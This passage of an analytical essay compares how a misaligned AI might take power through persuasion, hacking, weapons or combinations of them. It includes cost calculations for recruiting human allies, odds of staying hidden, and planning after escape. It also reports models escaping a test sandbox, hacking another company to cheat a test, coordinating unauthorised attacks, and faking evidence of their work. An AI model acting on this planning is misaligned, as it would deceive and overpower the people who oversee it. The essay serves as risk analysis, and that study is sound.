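Multiplying the chances together is also correct only if each chance applies to the people who got past the previous step. The chance of acting, for example, has to be the chance among people the AI has persuaded. Researchers usually measure persuasion and action separately, and the petition experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that one may be a poor guide to the other. An AI may also be able to skip persuasion by finding helpers who already agree with it.

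It would be better to measure the action directly and divide the cost of a conversation by the share of people who act because of it. In the second experiment, that share was 19.7 per cent for signing a petition. The budget assumes 0.05 per cent for risky help, so it guesses that a conversation is about 400 times less likely to produce such help than a signature. The true share may be much higher or much lower.

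The $5.28 million figure is also based on the AI talking to people at random to find its system administrator or laboratory manager, which would be foolish. If it could identify suitable people beforehand, approaching them would be cheaper than random search as long as each conversation cost less than $2,640. At $50 a conversation, an ally would cost $100,000.

But there may not be enough suitable people. If only 500 people hold the right position, and each has a one in 2,000 chance of becoming an ally, an AI that talked to all of them would have only a 22 per cent chance of winning at least one. The chance would be lower still if people in such positions are harder to persuade than the average person, as they may be.

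The formula leaves out time and the risk of discovery. If an AI asked for help only from people it had already persuaded, it would make 100,000 risky requests to get 1,000 allies. It would have an even chance of staying hidden only if each request had at most about a 1 in 144,000 chance of exposing it.

### Hacking

Hacking, like persuasion, works by sending information. It needs only a computer, a network connection, and a flaw in somebody's software or security. If persuasion needs no physical resources, neither does hacking.

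Hacking may have fewer missing inputs than persuasion. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares dangers by what an AI's user would still lack. A user with AI-written propaganda still needs an audience that trusts it, and a user with good laboratory advice from an AI still needs the materials and the laboratory. Cyberattacks take place entirely online, so an AI can supply most of what they require by itself.

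The think tank's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet during a test of their hacking ability. They then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. They didn't have to persuade anyone to let them in. Weeks earlier, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate unauthorised attacks, and OpenAI noticed after this caused an outage. It fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but being discovered didn't stop the agents, which rebuilt their means of communication within days.

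In the British test of the same month, a model tried to persuade the software maintainer and failed. Two incidents involving different models and tasks prove little, but they suggest that AIs may currently be better at getting past computers than past people who are on their guard.

Persuasion has some advantages over hacking. A company can fix a software flaw on millions of machines overnight, but nobody can make people less susceptible to a good argument that quickly. Defenders against hacking also have AI. According to CSIS, Hugging Face used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 events from the attack in hours rather than days. But an attack that works on one computer will often work on every computer with the same software, while an AI whose argument wins over one person in 20 has to start again with the next person.

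The bigger limitation is that hacking gives control only over things that computers control. An AI might break into a bank and move money, but it can't sign a paper lease or open a hand-operated bolt by hacking. The OpenAI models obtained information about a test, which is much less than power over human affairs.

### Weapons

Weapons need materials, equipment and skilled people. Evidence collected by CSIS on biology shows that the gap between advice and results can be large. In one study, non-experts using an AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 people working in a laboratory found no significant benefit from AI in completing all the stages.

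The trial used models from the middle of 2025, so today's models might do better. In August 2026, researchers reported making 16 working viruses, which infect only bacteria, from AI-generated genomes. They made and tested nearly 300 candidates, using specialist models, expert staff and a well-equipped laboratory. This was a large advance in what AI can design, but an AI on its own would still have lacked the staff and the laboratory. Nuclear weapons would be even harder for an AI to obtain, because they require uranium, special factories and usually a state.

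Persuasion might supply what is missing, if an AI could win over someone who already has a laboratory or an arsenal. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, led a small team that studied whether AI could wipe out humanity. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer reports that it would be very hard but not impossible, and that an AI would need four things:

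1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it is doing for long enough;
4. the ability to carry on without people.

On this account, persuasion is part of the weapons route, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two takes fewer resources. Causing extinction would also require much more than taking power. An AI that wanted only to rule might never have to use a weapon, as long as people believed it could.

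The website TakeOverBench also treats the routes as overlapping. It lists the abilities an AI would need for one takeover scenario based on persuasion and another based on weapons of mass destruction. Both lists include hacking, long-term planning, copying itself to other machines, and awareness of its own situation. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, by PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, concedes that such scenarios have had little serious academic study and that nobody knows how good an AI would have to be at each task. The lists are therefore informed opinion, but it is hard to imagine an AI taking over by persuasion if it could not plan ahead or survive the loss of one computer.

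| Input | Persuasion | Hacking | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and a network connection | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Someone who listens and believes | Needed | Sometimes useful | Needed to recruit helpers |
| A flaw in software or security | Not needed | Needed | Useful for taking over existing weapons |
| Materials and equipment | Allies need them later | Only what the AI takes over | Needed |
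| Skilled hands | Allies supply them | Mostly not needed | Needed, from people or robots |

### How one route supplies another

An AI could combine these routes instead of choosing one, and on Cold Takes, Karnofsky expects AIs to do this. In one of his examples, AIs running on a company's servers exploit security holes to fake the evidence of what they are doing. The company thinks they are hard at work on its business while they use its servers as a headquarters. They keep this up long enough to recruit a few important people, then use threats to control others in powerful positions, and so gain military resources.

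Combining methods can be cheaper than using any one alone. Suppose a plan requires access to a company's server and a signed lease on a building. Persuading an employee to give access costs $100,000, while hacking the server costs $10,000. Persuading someone to sign the lease costs $5,000, and hacking can't produce a real signature. At these invented prices, persuasion alone costs $105,000, hacking alone fails, and hacking the server but persuading someone to sign the lease costs $15,000.

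Each route can also make the others easier. If hacking gave an AI control of a channel with a large audience, the cost of an ally in the worked budget could fall from $5,280 towards $100. An ally with the right password might make a difficult hack easy. Stolen money could pay people whom the AI had failed to persuade. Similarly, one skill can help build another. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom thinks an AI that was good at AI research could use this to give itself better social skills.

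Even if persuasion becomes easier, it could also become less useful to an AI as machines take over work from people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is mainly about people using AI to seize power, argues that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then no longer have to win human supporters. A misaligned AI could benefit in the same way. It would have to get human soldiers to obey, but if an army consisted largely of robots, it might only have to hack them, or might already be the system that runs them.

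### Cost per success

An AI choosing between plans would consider each plan's chance of success as well as the cost of trying it. Suppose one plan costs $1 million and has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, while another costs $50 million and has a 10 per cent chance. Although the first plan costs far less to try, a success costs $1 billion on average with it, compared with $500 million with the second.

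Those averages assume that the AI can fail and try again, perhaps hundreds of times. With $50 million, it could try the first plan 50 times and would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A single attempt at the second plan, for the same money, would have twice that chance. If people shut the AI down after its first failure, it would get only one attempt, and the second plan would be 100 times as likely to succeed.

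The price matters even less if the AI places a high value on taking over. Let *V* be the dollar value it places on success. The first plan has an expected net value of 0.001*V* minus $1 million, and the second has 0.1*V* minus $50 million. The first is higher only if *V* is below about $495 million, and then both are negative. So whenever the cheap plan is worth trying, the expensive one is better.

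An AI with only $1 million can't choose the expensive plan, so a low price matters most to an AI that has just escaped and owns nothing. It might start with the cheapest method, whether persuasion or hacking, and use the proceeds to pay for one more likely to work.

There are no good estimates of each route's chances, so nobody can say which real route resembles which of these plans. Even for AI catastrophe as a whole, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes estimates of 99.99 per cent from one researcher and 10 to 20 per cent from Hinton, who says that anyone giving such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Dividing a rough cost by a wild guess at one route's chances would not produce a useful figure.

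### Avoiding, borrowing and postponing physical needs

An AI that took power by any of these routes would still need something to keep power stations and chip factories running, because its chips need electricity and eventually wear out. Today people do this work, and an AI inside a commercial product relies on it.

The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could rule the world without robots by making people work for it, but that it would need those people until it had machines to replace them. If it killed everyone before then, its computers would soon stop too. In the post's scenario, an AI takes over one country by social manipulation, has robots build more robots there for about a year, and only then attacks the rest of the world. Persuasion comes first because it needs few physical resources, whereas the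 post expects the robots to need an infrastructure comparable in size to the whole world economy.

According to the post, the AI is most vulnerable during the building phase, since other countries could notice the construction and bomb it. One reply is that the AI might not have to hide anything. Companies would be glad to buy robots that could run a factory or data centre, and would help with whatever the robots couldn't yet do. The AI's future opponents would then build its infrastructure for profit, so it wouldn't have to pay or fight for it. This is plausible, and it requires very little persuasion, since companies would want the robots for the work they do.

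Other critics think the post greatly overstates how many robots an AI would need. Solar panels last 25 years or more, so a few robots might keep some computers running on salvaged parts while they slowly built more robots. But the first few robots would have to survive every breakdown, and each machine they made from scrap might be worse than the last. *One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans* points out how much industry complex machines require, from mining silicon to making chips, casting metal and assembling the parts. An AI that wanted to survive would have good reason to keep people around while it built that industry, or to wait until people had built it.

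An AI may be able to take power first and acquire factories later. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer, argues that an AI in control would be in no hurry, because people who have lost control will probably not regain it and the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

This is a good answer to the claim that an AI must own factories before it can take over, but the AI would still need physical resources later. It also assumes that the AI's control would last while people still ran the power stations. If the workers could stop work together and switch the AI off, they could take back control, so by definition there would have been no takeover.

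Human rulers have always had this problem. No dictator can run a power grid alone, yet workers seldom bring a dictator down by all refusing to work at once. Most people do their jobs, and a police officer will usually arrest someone because a computer lists a warrant, without asking who entered it. An AI in charge of such a system might hold on to power for a long time, but it would have to keep paying, persuading or threatening people after the takeover.

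### Self-sustaining AI

This dependence would end if AI became self-sustaining, or "self-sufficient", as Cotra usually calls it. Her test, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, is whether the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair and replace everything they ran on. To keep growing, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources.

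Clark writes that "true takeover requires human redundancy", and treats progress towards self-sustaining AI as a measure of how much bargaining power people are losing. Cotra thinks AIs would have to be self-sustaining before killing everyone, but that they could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical work. They might even become self-sustaining partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need. Cotra is probably right, since depending on other people's labour hasn't stopped human rulers from holding power. But Clark's point about bargaining power still applies, because an AI has to give workers some reason to keep working for as long as it needs them.

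How much longer AIs will need people is very uncertain. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra's median estimate is ten years and Lee's is 50. Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even after it works. He once wrote about small delivery robots at a university that seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots were still uncommon. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from one humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones. The forum post's figure of one year looks very optimistic by comparison, though its AI would have a whole country's industry to work with.

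Cotra also mentions that, instead of relying on ordinary robots, a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves and could take over the work. Lee suspects that this would take decades too. The AI would still need people or robots to do the early laboratory work.

The cost of persuasion depends on how many people AIs need in the meantime. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions. Those people already work for wages, so an AI would need willing helpers only if the rest of society tried to cut it off. At the budget's rate of 2,000 conversations per ally, recruiting even 10 million people would take 20 billion conversations, more than two for everyone on Earth, and cost about $53 billion.

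If AIs needed fewer people, they could recruit enough helpers to survive much more easily. Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of defectors or people acting under threat could matter a great deal. She imagines unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He doubts a few thousand workers would be enough, because the jobs are scattered around the world. For example, if the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

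Lee also thinks an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could use humanoid robots and keep repairing them, even if they broke down every week. If he is right, by the time a thousand human helpers were enough, the AI would hardly need them.
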